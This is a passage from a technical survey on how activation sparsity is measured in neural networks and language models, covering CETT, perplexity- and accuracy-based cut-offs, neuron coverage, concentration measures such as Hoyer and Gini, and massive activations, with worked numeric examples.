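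Cancellation can also violate the search's assumption that CETT rises with the cut-off. On a single token, CETT may fall because dropping a second neuron can cancel the error from dropping the first. The average over many tokens should rise more consistently, and Zhang and colleagues' average CETT did rise with sparsity. Using one bound for every layer is more questionable, because a 20% error that is harmless in one layer could be harmful in another.

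Luo and colleagues compared CETT with top-k and with a single fixed cut-off for all layers. At any given sparsity, CETT gave the lowest prediction error, and its benchmark scores were as good or better. They conclude that it identifies weakly contributing neurons most accurately. But CETT ranks neurons by the length of their output vectors, while the versions of top-k and the fixed cut-off that they tested rank them by gate value. Some of CETT's advantage may therefore come from ranking neurons by a better quantity rather than from how it sets its cut-offs.

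### Searching for a 1% rise in perplexity

Using CETT requires choosing a bound instead of a cut-off, which is no less arbitrary. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang and colleagues tried bounds from 0.01 to 0.5. They report that performance began to drop sharply at the same CETT in the models they trained with four different activation functions, so they suggest that value as a practical bound. Luo and colleagues instead set the bound according to the model's performance.

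Their measure is called CETT-PPL-1%. PPL stands for perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The method finds the CETT at which perplexity is 1% higher than in the unmodified model:

1. Run the unmodified model on a validation text and record its average prediction error.
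2. Start with a range of possible CETT values from 0 to 1.
3. Take the midpoint of the range and find the cut-off in each layer that produces this CETT.
4. Run the model on the same text, leaving out every neuron below its layer's cut-off, and record the new prediction error.
5. Compute exp(new error − original error), the factor by which perplexity has risen.
6. If the factor is below 1.01, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue with the lower half.
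7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the range is very narrow, then report the fraction of neurons below the cut-offs as the activation sparsity.

Luo and colleagues checked that perplexity rises steadily with CETT, which the search requires. When they tracked sparsity during training, they searched for one CETT value that raised average perplexity by 1% over the last five saved versions of the model, and applied it to all the earlier versions. This made the curve smoother, but the rise in perplexity was not exactly 1% for each version.

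The 1% tolerance for increased perplexity is based on benchmark results. Across ten models, half with ReLU and half with SiLU, a 1% rise in perplexity lowered the average score by 0.16 points on common-sense questions and 0.30 points on reading comprehension. A 5% rise lowered the scores by 0.50 and 2.21 points, respectively. A 5% tolerance would therefore look almost harmless if only common sense were tested.

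CETT-PPL-1% can also be applied to ReLU models. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, it counted 61% fewer neurons as active than the usual rule, which counts every non-zero neuron. Its results are therefore not comparable with the exact counts that researchers report for ReLU models, although both are called activation sparsity.

### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues use benchmark accuracy instead of perplexity. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance, and they measure it with top-p:

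1. Run the unmodified model on a benchmark and record its accuracy.
2. Choose which vector to sparsify, such as h or the gate vector, and a list of values for p.
3. For each p, run the benchmark again. On every token and in every layer, keep the entries that top-p selects and set the others to zero.
4. Record the accuracy and the average fraction of entries set to zero.
5. Divide each accuracy by the original one. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the result is at least 0.99.

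The procedure needs no calibration text or extra training. For the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion parameters), average critical sparsity across the tasks tested was 74% for h and 53% for the gate vector. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because rules tailored to each layer might allow more zeros.

Accuracy is a coarser test than perplexity. Any change in the predicted probabilities can affect perplexity, but accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly may lose six of them before it falls below 99% of its original accuracy, and chance flips could account for much of that loss. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this problem, but the critical sparsity measured on a single benchmark may be imprecise.

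Keeping 99% of accuracy is also a looser requirement on benchmarks where a model scores close to chance. On questions with two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. A model that scores 90% can fall to 89.1% and still meet this threshold, losing about 2% of its advantage over guessing. A model that scores 52% can fall to 51.5%, losing about a quarter of its advantage. The weaker model may therefore seem to need fewer neurons just because it had little advantage to lose, which affects comparisons of critical sparsity between tasks.

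The form of the answer can also affect a model's critical sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning before answering. On a test of general knowledge, zeroing more activations made its answers longer, until many exceeded the length limit and its accuracy fell sharply. The model might have had a higher critical sparsity if longer answers had been allowed.

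### Active or indispensable

CETT-PPL-1% and critical sparsity test whether the model can do without certain neurons, rather than whether those neurons are active. This is more useful for many purposes, and the 1% tolerance at least has a clear meaning, which a cut-off of 0.1 does not. But both procedures test the dropped neurons as a group. They remove neurons from smallest output to largest until performance suffers, then count every neuron larger than the last one removed as active. If one neuron with a small output is essential, the search may have to stop there, and many larger neurons that contribute nothing useful will also count as active.

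The answer also depends on what replaces the missing activations. When Xu and colleagues zeroed the smaller half of the inputs to the linear layers of Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to 8.34. They then added learned vectors that were the same for every input, and perplexity fell to 7.95, even though the vectors had been learned from a different collection of text. About a quarter of the increase therefore came from a constant shift in the model's internal values rather than the loss of input-specific information. With such a correction, a search would identify more of the model's neurons as unnecessary.

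Both procedures depend on the text or benchmark used to measure performance, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge for their own metric. To compare arithmetic with translation, a researcher can set the cut-offs once, on general text, and count the neurons that exceed them in each task. The researcher can instead repeat the search for each task and count the neurons the model needs to maintain its performance on that task. The two methods could rank the tasks differently, for example if arithmetic produces many large activations that the model doesn't need.

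## How the choice of threshold changes the result

Changing the threshold can reverse a comparison between two tasks. Suppose one task produces the same vector A as before and another produces B in the same layer:

A = (4, 4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

B = (2, 2, 2, 2, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05)

With a fixed cut-off of 0.1, A has ten active neurons and B has four. Raising the cut-off to 1 leaves A with two and B with four. A researcher who chose 0.1 would report that A's task engages 2.5 times as many neurons as B's, while one who chose 1 would report half as many.

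Under top-p, changing p also reverses the order, at about p = 0.875. At p = 0.9, A has six active neurons and B has four. At p = 0.8, A has two and B still has four. B's L1 total is 8.3, so its targets are 7.47 at p = 0.9 and 6.64 at p = 0.8. Three of its large neurons supply only 6, so both targets require a fourth.

### When the curves cross

Plotting the count against the cut-off shows whether a comparison depends on the threshold:

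N(τ) = number of neurons with |h_i| > τ

| Cut-off τ | Active in A | Active in B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 up to 0.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 up to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 up to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 and above | 0 | 0 |

The two curves cross at thresholds of 0.2 and 2, so whether A's task engages fewer neurons than B's depends on the threshold. If A's curve never rose above B's, A's task would engage fewer neurons at every threshold except where the curves were tied.

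That condition is hard to meet. Each neuron adds one to N(τ) for every τ between 0 and |h_i|, so the area under the curve equals the vector's L1 norm, which is 9.6 for A and 8.3 for B. If two vectors have the same L1 norm, their curves have the same area, so they must either coincide or cross. Researchers sometimes rescale activations to a common L1 norm so that neither task ranks higher just because its activations are larger. If they then apply the same fixed cut-off to both tasks, the order depends on which cut-off they choose, unless the two curves are identical. If one task has more active neurons at some cut-offs and fewer at none, it also has more total activity, which may be simpler to report.

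Concentration measures such as the Hoyer and Gini scores avoid the cut-off by summarising the whole vector in one number.

### Differences measured in language models

In real models, the threshold rule can change the count by more than half. When Luo and colleagues replaced the non-zero count with CETT-PPL-1% in their 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the count fell by 61%.

Dropping weakly contributing neurons preserves the order of the tasks if it removes the same share from each, but even a modest difference in that share can reverse the order. Suppose one task has 200 non-zero neurons, of which 61% contribute weakly, and another has 180, of which 50% do. After the weak neurons are dropped, the first task has 78 neurons and the second has 90.

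The tolerance for increased perplexity matters as well. Luo and colleagues also tried 10%, and the average loss in reading comprehension kept growing. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores across their ten models, in points, and the change for the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model alone:

| Rise in perplexity | Common sense, ten models | Reading comprehension, ten models | Reading comprehension, 0.8B ReLU |
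|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16 | −0.30 | −1.6 |
| 5% | −0.50 | −2.21 | −2.6 |
| 10% | −0.45 | −3.64 | −4.5 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. At the 10% tolerance, the largest ReLU model lost 0.3 points on reading comprehension, while a SiLU model with 0.4 billion parameters lost 6.5. Some models' scores rose at the 1% tolerance, so part of the variation is probably noise. Still, two models measured at the same tolerance may have lost different amounts of ability, even if their perplexity rose equally.

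The activation function even determines which way sparsity moves during training. On this metric, more training data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser. Luo and colleagues fitted these curves to the activation ratio, where D is the amount of training data in billions of tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to each model:

ReLU: ratio = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

SiLU: ratio = A₀ − c/D^α

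For the 0.8-billion-parameter models, the fitted ReLU curve falls from about 10.0% at 10 billion tokens to 8.5% at 100 billion, toward a limit (A₀) of 7.2%. The SiLU curve rises from about 32.6% to 37.7% over the same range, toward a limit of 38.3%. Counting non-zeros would have missed this rise. Since Luo and colleagues applied one CETT value to all the saved versions of a model, the rise means that the SiLU model needed more neurons to reproduce its layers' outputs within the same relative error.

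### Neuron coverage

Software engineers ran into the threshold problem several years earlier. They often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This tells them little about a neural network, which runs almost the same lines of code on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

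coverage = (number of neurons with output > t on at least one test) / (number of neurons)

This is the union of active neurons, taken over tests instead of tokens. The paper's formula has a "for all" sign, which would require a neuron to exceed t on every test, but the text describes the union. The results also fit the union, since coverage rose with more tests.

In all fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues examined, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code but covered at most 34% of the neurons at a threshold of t = 0.75. In three classifiers of handwritten digits, ten inputs covered 26% to 33% of the neurons, and the full test set of 10,000 images covered 58% to 84%. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on t. They used 0.75 for this comparison, 0.25 in an experiment on the variety of generated tests, and 0 in their main search for errors.

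One of their experiments also shows how little a count can reveal about which neurons are active. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, they compared pairs of images. When both images showed the same digit, each activated 84.1 neurons on average and the two shared 74.2. When the digits differed, each activated 83.6 on average, but the two shared only 45.9. Random sets of that size would share about 26.

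Later researchers tested whether higher coverage meant better tests. *DeepXplore* and its successors had found many errors, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such results to how the tests were made. The test generators were already searching for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make the network fail, and would probably have found them without high coverage.

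Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these early checks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples to also push inactive neurons towards activity. They then built 2,095 test sets for eight image networks and measured coverage with t at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the share of successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Coverage also correlated negatively with how natural the images were in 44 of 64 results.

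These findings are evidence against using the number of active neurons to measure how much of a network's behaviour the inputs exercise. They don't show that the number is uninformative on ordinary inputs, because Harel-Canada and colleagues raised it artificially, and an image designed to activate more neurons may activate them in combinations that no natural image would. The researchers object to using neuron coverage (NC) as a goal, but they also write, "We do not claim that NC is useless".

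*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a better coverage measure. High coverage shows that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned. If the training data lacked something important, the network may have no neurons for it, and tests with the same gap can still reach high coverage.

### Removing the threshold from coverage

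Neural Coverage (NLC) was an attempt to avoid using a threshold. It measures how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) agree with NLC's designers that thresholds distort neurons' continuous outputs, but show that removing the threshold also has a drawback.

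Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, whereas if 10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%.

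Ordinary neuron coverage has neither problem. Once a neuron has exceeded a fixed threshold, it stays covered whatever inputs follow, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter. This is less of an advantage when comparing tasks, because a count that can only grow favours whichever task has more inputs.

### Coverage in language models

Engineers have since applied neuron coverage to language models. *LeCov* (2024) includes it among several criteria for deciding which tests to run first and for guiding the search for new ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested it on four models as a way to tell ordinary queries from attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They chose the thresholds by hand, and the highest was 500 times the lowest:

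| Model | Threshold | Coverage by 1,500 ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.1 | 53% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.25 | 77% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.75 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 50 | 52% |

The coverage figures are for the outputs of the feed-forward layers, whose coordinates are not feed-forward neurons. They also can't show that Pythia engages a larger share of its network than Gemma does, because a different threshold for either model could reverse the order. Zhou and colleagues don't make that claim, and say they are interested in how coverage changes between sets of queries rather than in its exact value.

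The threshold also limits how large a change in coverage can be measured. Pythia's coverage was already 93%, so no additional query could raise it by more than 7 percentage points. At a higher threshold, the same queries would have covered less, leaving more room for a difference to appear. If the threshold is too high, however, almost nothing exceeds it on any query, so coverage stays near zero.

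### One threshold for every layer

Zhou and colleagues recorded the largest value that each unit of Llama-2-7B-Chat reached on a set of queries. The average and variance of these values grew with depth, so a single threshold selects more units from the later layers, as it does with neuron outputs in LLaMA-2 7B.

This can distort a comparison between tasks, even though both tasks run through the same layers. Take a model with an early and a late layer of ten neurons each. Typical activations are 0.5 or 0.01 in the early layer and 20 or 2 in the late one:

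| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | six at 0.5, four at 0.01 | two at 20, eight at 2 |
| Arithmetic | two at 0.5, eight at 0.01 | six at 20, four at 2 |

Relative to each layer's scale, translation has more strong activations early and arithmetic has more of them late. The total count gives a different picture at each threshold:

| Threshold | Translation (early + late) | Arithmetic (early + late) |
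|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in both layers | 6 + 10 = 16 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| 1 in both layers | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 10 in both layers | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| 0.1 early, 10 late | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

With a threshold of 0.1, every late neuron is active on both tasks, so only the early layer affects the comparison, and translation seems to engage more neurons. With a threshold of 10, only the late layer affects it, and arithmetic seems to engage more. With a threshold of 1, the tasks look identical in both layers. With a separate threshold for each layer, the two tasks have equal totals but different counts in each layer, so the total should be reported with the count for each layer.

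Pei and colleagues dealt with scale by rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 when layers had different ranges:

scaled output = (output − smallest in layer) / (largest in layer − smallest in layer)

Min-max scaling, which maps the smallest activation to 0 and the largest to 1, makes every neuron's status depend on those two values. Suppose eight neurons have an activation of 0.2 and two have an activation of 4. After scaling, the eight are at 0 and the two are at 1, so two neurons are active at any threshold from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If one of the small activations falls from 0.2 to 0, the other seven rise from 0 to 0.05 after scaling. At a threshold of 0, lowering that one activation therefore raises the number of active neurons from two to nine. Conversely, a single massive activation can push nearly every other neuron below a positive threshold.

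### Calibrating on one dataset

Researchers may calibrate each layer's cut-off on a small sample of text, because storing activations takes a lot of space. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes for 8,000 queries, and they ruled out several coverage measures because these require each neuron's range over the whole training set.

When cut-offs are calibrated on one dataset and kept fixed for others, a change in the scale of the activations changes the number of neurons counted as active. Suppose that activation sizes in a layer follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 on web text, and a researcher sets the cut-off at 1.61 so that 20% of neurons are active. On computer code, the distribution has the same shape, but every value is 1.5 times as large. The share above the cut-off is then exp(−1.61/1.5), or 34%. The researcher might conclude that code engages far more neurons,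 although the activity is spread over the neurons in the same way and is only stronger. Recalibrating the cut-off on code would bring the share back to 20% and remove the difference.

Choosing a cut-off to match a target share of active neurons on one dataset may not determine the count on another. If a researcher calibrates on B so that 40% of neurons are active, any cut-off from 0.05 up to 2 meets the target. But on A, ten neurons are active if the cut-off is below 0.2 and two if it isn't.

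The performance guarantee may not hold for a particular task either. The 1% in CETT-PPL-1% is the allowed increase in perplexity on the validation text, which Luo and colleagues drew from the same mixture as the training data. At the 10% tolerance, the accuracy of their smallest ReLU model fell only from 60.8% to 60.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but from 30.1% to 24.6% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Many of the neurons that the method left out as weak contributors evidently mattered for LAMBADA. BoolQ may be less sensitive partly because a model can score well above zero by guessing.

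Szatkowski and colleagues warn that calibrated thresholds may overfit the calibration data, though they don't measure how much. Top-p avoids this problem, but the researcher still has to choose p.

Calibrating the threshold on only one of the two tasks being compared treats them unequally. An equal mixture of both, or general text that contains little of either, is fairer. Repeating the analysis with each task as the calibration set would show whether the choice matters. The researcher should count neurons on different texts from those used for calibration.

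### Reporting a thresholded count

Before they look at the tasks, researchers should decide and write down which vector they will measure, how they will combine tokens, which text they will use for calibration and which threshold will give the main result. Otherwise they can try several settings and keep the one that shows the difference they expected, perhaps without noticing. With A and B, someone who expected either result could find a reasonable-looking threshold that produced it. Researchers can use other tasks to choose the settings, as long as those tasks are not part of the final comparison.

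Researchers should also plot their results at many thresholds. Szatkowski and colleagues, for example, plot accuracy against sparsity over a range of p, so readers can see what happens on either side of the 99% mark. To compare tasks, researchers can plot the activation ratio against the threshold, with one curve for each task and a separate plot for each layer. A logarithmic scale for the threshold helps because activations can span several orders of magnitude.

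If the curves cross, researchers should report where they cross and which task has more active neurons on each side. The order at lower cut-offs could still be worth reporting if the curves cross only at a cut-off so high that dropping the neurons below it would ruin the model's output. Few people would call those neurons inactive. Measuring how much perplexity rises at each cut-off would show which ones are worth comparing.

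Each curve also needs an interval that shows how much it might change with different inputs. Tokens from the same text tend to have similar activations, so 200 prompts of 200 tokens each carry much less information than 40,000 unrelated tokens would. If any two tokens in a prompt have a correlation of ρ and each prompt has m tokens, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

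1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 11, and the correct interval is 3.3 times as wide as one that treats the tokens as independent. Resampling whole prompts takes care of this without an estimate of ρ:

1. For each task, draw as many prompts as the original sample contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Compute both tasks' curves from these prompts, and subtract one from the other at each threshold.
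3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. At each threshold, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the cut-offs come from a small calibration sample, the researcher should resample that text too and recompute the cut-offs each time. Otherwise, the confidence interval will leave out the uncertainty from calibration.

With 50 thresholds, there are 50 intervals, and the chance that at least one misses the true difference is greater than 5%. An interval that excludes zero at one isolated threshold is therefore weak evidence of a difference, particularly if the curves are close together elsewhere. The researcher can use the threshold chosen in advance for the main test, or compute a wider band that covers the whole curve with 95% confidence.

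## Measures of concentration that need no threshold

A concentration measure scores how unevenly a layer spreads its activity over its neurons. It uses every activation, so it doesn't need the cut-off that determined whether A or B had more active neurons.

### The formulas

The measures below ignore the order and the sign of the activations. Let n be the number of neurons, L1 the sum of the absolute activations, and L2 the square root of the sum of their squares. If L1 stays the same, L2 grows as activity becomes more concentrated. For example, (2, 2) and (4, 0) both have an L1 of 4, but their L2 values are 2.83 and 4. The Hoyer measure turns this into a score from 0, when all neurons are equally active, to 1, when only one is active:

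Hoyer = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

Saphra and Lopez used the ratio L2/L1 directly to compare activations with gradients.

The Treves–Rolls measure (the squared mean divided by the mean square, low for sparse activity) has the same two ingredients:

a = L1² / (n × L2²), so Hoyer = √n (1 − √a) / (√n − 1)

The two measures always rank vectors of the same length in the same order of sparsity, so reporting both adds no evidence. Using L1 here means taking absolute values first. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* takes them because its neural responses can be negative, and the entries of h in a gated layer can be negative too. Without absolute values, (1, −1) would have a mean of zero and therefore an a of zero, so two equally active neurons would look sparser than one.

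The Gini index uses ranks instead of squares. With the absolute activations sorted from smallest to largest, so that |h|₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest,

Gini = Σ_k (2k − n − 1) |h|₍ₖ₎ / (n × L1)

The Gini index also has a graphical meaning. If we order the neurons from least to most active, we can plot the share of total activity held by the first 10%, 20% and so on. The plot is a straight diagonal when all neurons are equally active and a curve that falls below the diagonal when they aren't. The Gini index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

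Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so the largest activations dominate it:

kurtosis = n × Σ h_i⁴ / (Σ h_i²)²

Statisticians usually subtract the mean before computing kurtosis, but the sparsity literature often doesn't.

Jin, Yin and colleagues rely mainly on top-k energy in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), where they relate the sparsity of the last hidden state to task difficulty. Top-k energy is the share of the squared activations that the largest k% of coordinates hold:

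top-k energy = (Σ of h_i² over the largest k%) / (Σ of h_i² over all coordinates)

They also report an effective rank, computed from the same shares of squared activation:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i) / n, where p_i = h_i² / Σ_j h_j²

Multiplying this by n gives the number of equally active coordinates that would have the same entropy. The name can mislead because effective rank usually describes a matrix whose rows are the vectors for many inputs, and measures how many directions those vectors spread over. Jin and colleagues compute theirs on one vector at a time.

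The table gives each measure's value for three simple cases and for A and B:

| Measure | All equal | One active | 100 of 1,000 equally active | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Treves–Rolls | 1 | 1/n | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Gini | 0 | 1 − 1/n | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | n | 10 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Top-20% energy | 20% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1/n | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

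A is sparser than B in every row, regardless of which one the thresholded counts rank as sparser. However, top-k energy still depends on the choice of k. At k = 40%, it is 99.3% for A and 99.9% for B, which reverses the order.

Scores on different measures are not comparable. When a tenth of the neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, Hoyer is 0.71 and Gini is 0.90. A score above zero also does not mean that a vector is sparse in any interesting sense. *Creative destruction* gives the Treves–Rolls value of normally distributed noise as 0.64. For a long vector of this noise, Hoyer is about 0.20, Gini is about 0.41, and the largest 10% of coordinates hold about 44% of the energy. In the smallest transformer that Jin and colleagues trained, the largest 10% held about 42%, so its last hidden state was no more concentrated than noise.

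They also report the average absolute activation, L1/n, as a complementary measure. It depends on the overall scale, as they acknowledge, so doubling every activation doubles it. It measures the amount of activity, and is of little use for comparing concentration unless the vectors have similar lengths.

### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) by asking how a score should respond to six changes:

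| Criterion | Change | Example | Sparsity should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move activity from a larger entry to a smaller one | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 2, 3, 4) | fall |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same number | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 2, 6, 10) | stay the same |
| Rising tide | Add the same amount to every entry | (1, 3, 5) → (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | fall |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the vector | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | stay the same |
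| Bill Gates | Make one entry enormous | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 1, 3, 20) | rise |
| Babies | Add zeros | (0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | rise |

(The paper's list of examples has the rising-tide inequality the wrong way round and clones only part of the vector. The table follows the paper's formal definitions.)

The criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure meeting Robin Hood and scaling also meets Bill Gates, and that adding cloning guarantees babies. Their results for five of the measures are:

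| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Thresholded L0 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. L0 fails Robin Hood because (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) each have one zero, and it fails Bill Gates because it counts a 20 the same as a 5. Kurtosis can move the wrong way, rising when (0.3, 1, 2) changes to the slightly more even (0.31, 0.99, 2).

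Some of these results depend on how the measure is normalised. Hurley and Rickard count zeros, so a higher L0 score means a sparser vector. Cloning doubles the number of zeros but leaves their fraction unchanged, so activation sparsity meets cloning but L0 doesn't. Hurley and Rickard's kurtosis lacks the factor n in the formula above, and adding it makes kurtosis meet cloning and babies. In *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015), Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues find that the Gini index fails cloning, because they divide by n + 1 where Hurley and Rickard divide by n. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, this difference changes the score by about 0.05%.

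The Hoyer measure fails only the cloning criterion, and this failure matters just as little in a wide layer. Cloning (0, 1, 3, 5) lowers its Hoyer score from 0.48 to 0.37, but cloning a vector of 2,048 activations lowers the score by less than 1%. The Treves–Rolls measure was not among the fifteen, but it meets all six criteria if it is reversed so that higher values mean greater sparsity. It meets the cloning criterion because it depends only on the mean and mean square of the activations, which cloning doesn't change. Some neuroscientists rescale the measure to run exactly from 0 to 1, but this puts n back into the formula, so the measure no longer meets the cloning criterion.

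Hurley and Rickard's table of all fifteen measures also appears to contain a mistake. It lists L2/L1 as failing the rising-tide criterion and Hoyer as meeting it, but rising tide doesn't change n, and for a fixed n the two measures rise and fall together. In the rising-tide example, L2/L1 falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

### Whether the criteria suit neurons

The first four criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on wealth inequality. Dalton thought that multiplying everyone's wealth should reduce inequality, but later economists revised this scaling rule. Applying each criterion to neurons requires an assumption that a researcher might reject.

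The scaling criterion makes sense for money, since measuring wealth in cents instead of dollars doesn't change how concentrated it is. But a measure that meets this criterion shares a weakness of top-p: ten neurons at 0.001 score the same as ten neurons at 4, although the first ten are barely active. A researcher who wants to know how strongly a task engages a layer should reject this criterion or also report the total activity.

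The Robin Hood criterion rests on the assumption that a unit of activity is worth the same in every neuron. This holds for money but not for activations, because rescaling a neuron's weights in W_up and W_down can change its activation without changing the model's behaviour. If this turns one of the 4s in A into 0.4, Hoyer rises from 0.68 to 0.78, indicating more sparsity, while Gini falls from 0.63 to 0.59, indicating less. Applying the formulas to the lengths of the neurons' output vectors removes this problem.

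Rising tide is based on treating zero as the natural baseline. But a neuron with an activation of 2 on every input adds a constant vector to the output, which carries no information about the task. If many neurons behave like this, the layer looks dense even when only a few respond to the input. Subtracting each neuron's average activation over general text before scoring would measure the response, though it would also count a neuron as responding when its activation drops to zero.

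The cloning and babies criteria concern comparisons between layers of different widths. A researcher who wants to know the size of the mechanism a task uses should reject cloning, because the cloned layer has twice as many neurons at work. The babies criterion is awkward because dead neurons make a layer score as sparser, just as they lower its activation ratio. Hurley and Rickard call cloning "arguable" for some applications, and note that Hoyer and Gini both meet every relevant criterion when the number of entries is fixed. The criteria therefore give no reason to prefer either measure for comparing two tasks in the same layer.

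### When concentration measures disagree

Meeting all six criteria doesn't guarantee the same answer. Pastor and colleagues describe a family of measures called pq-means. For a fixed n, these rank vectors by

(Σ |h_i|^p)^(1/p) / (Σ |h_i|^q)^(1/q), with p at most 1 and q above 1

where a lower value means a sparser vector. The whole family meets the six criteria once its members include the right power of n. With p = 1 and q = 2, the ratio is L1/L2, and A is sparser than B, as it is on Hoyer. With p = 0.1 and q = 2, B is sparser. A small p gives more weight to the weakest neurons, which are at 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B.

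The curves behind the Gini index show why this can happen. The two most active neurons hold 83% of the total in A and 48% in B, but the four most active hold 87.5% in A and 96% in B. The curves cross, so the order depends on which part of the curve a measure emphasises. If one curve lies below the other everywhere, all measures that satisfy the Robin Hood and scaling properties give the same order. Plotting the curves for two tasks is a useful check on a difference in any single score.

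Like L0, these measures don't identify the neurons involved. Reversing the order of A moves the two large activations to different neurons but leaves every score unchanged. A lifetime sparsity score describes a particular neuron, but *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that lifetime and population sparsity can be poorly correlated.

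### Massive activations

A few very large values can almost entirely determine a concentration score. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value in the hidden state, the vector passed from one transformer block to the next, massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values in a middle layer, and at most four were massive. These always occurred in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

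These values hardly vary with the input. When Sun and colleagues set the four to zero in one layer, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the four to their average values instead left both results almost the same as in the unmodified model. The model therefore depends on these values as constants, and they carry almost no information about the task.

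Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, two of them at 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest at 0.2. Its Hoyer score is 0.99. If half of the 0.2s fall to zero and the rest double, the Hoyer score is still 0.99, but the Gini index rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Massive values most affect measures that square the activations, and here the two largest account for more than 99.99% of the sum of squares.

Earlier researchers had described a related problem, outlier features, which are coordinates with large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA-2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which were coordinates with massive activations. Leaving out a few tokens would not remove the effect of outlier features on a score.

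Leaving out the first token removes the massive activations in LLaMA-2 13B, but not all of them in LLaMA-2 70B and Mistral 7B, where they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Averaging over tokens doesn't remove their effect, because a value of 2,600 on one token adds 13 to the average over 200 tokens, which is 65 times a typical value of 0.2.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) later repeated the zeroing test on a wider range of models and found more variation. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose from 7.3 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2 3B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon-2 11B. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model had no massive activations at all. The researchers found no clear way to tell essential massive activations from dispensable ones, so size alone is a poor guide to importance. The last hidden state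 should be safer to measure because massive activations usually fade in the last few layers, although they found that the largest values in Gemma 7B spike at the last layer.

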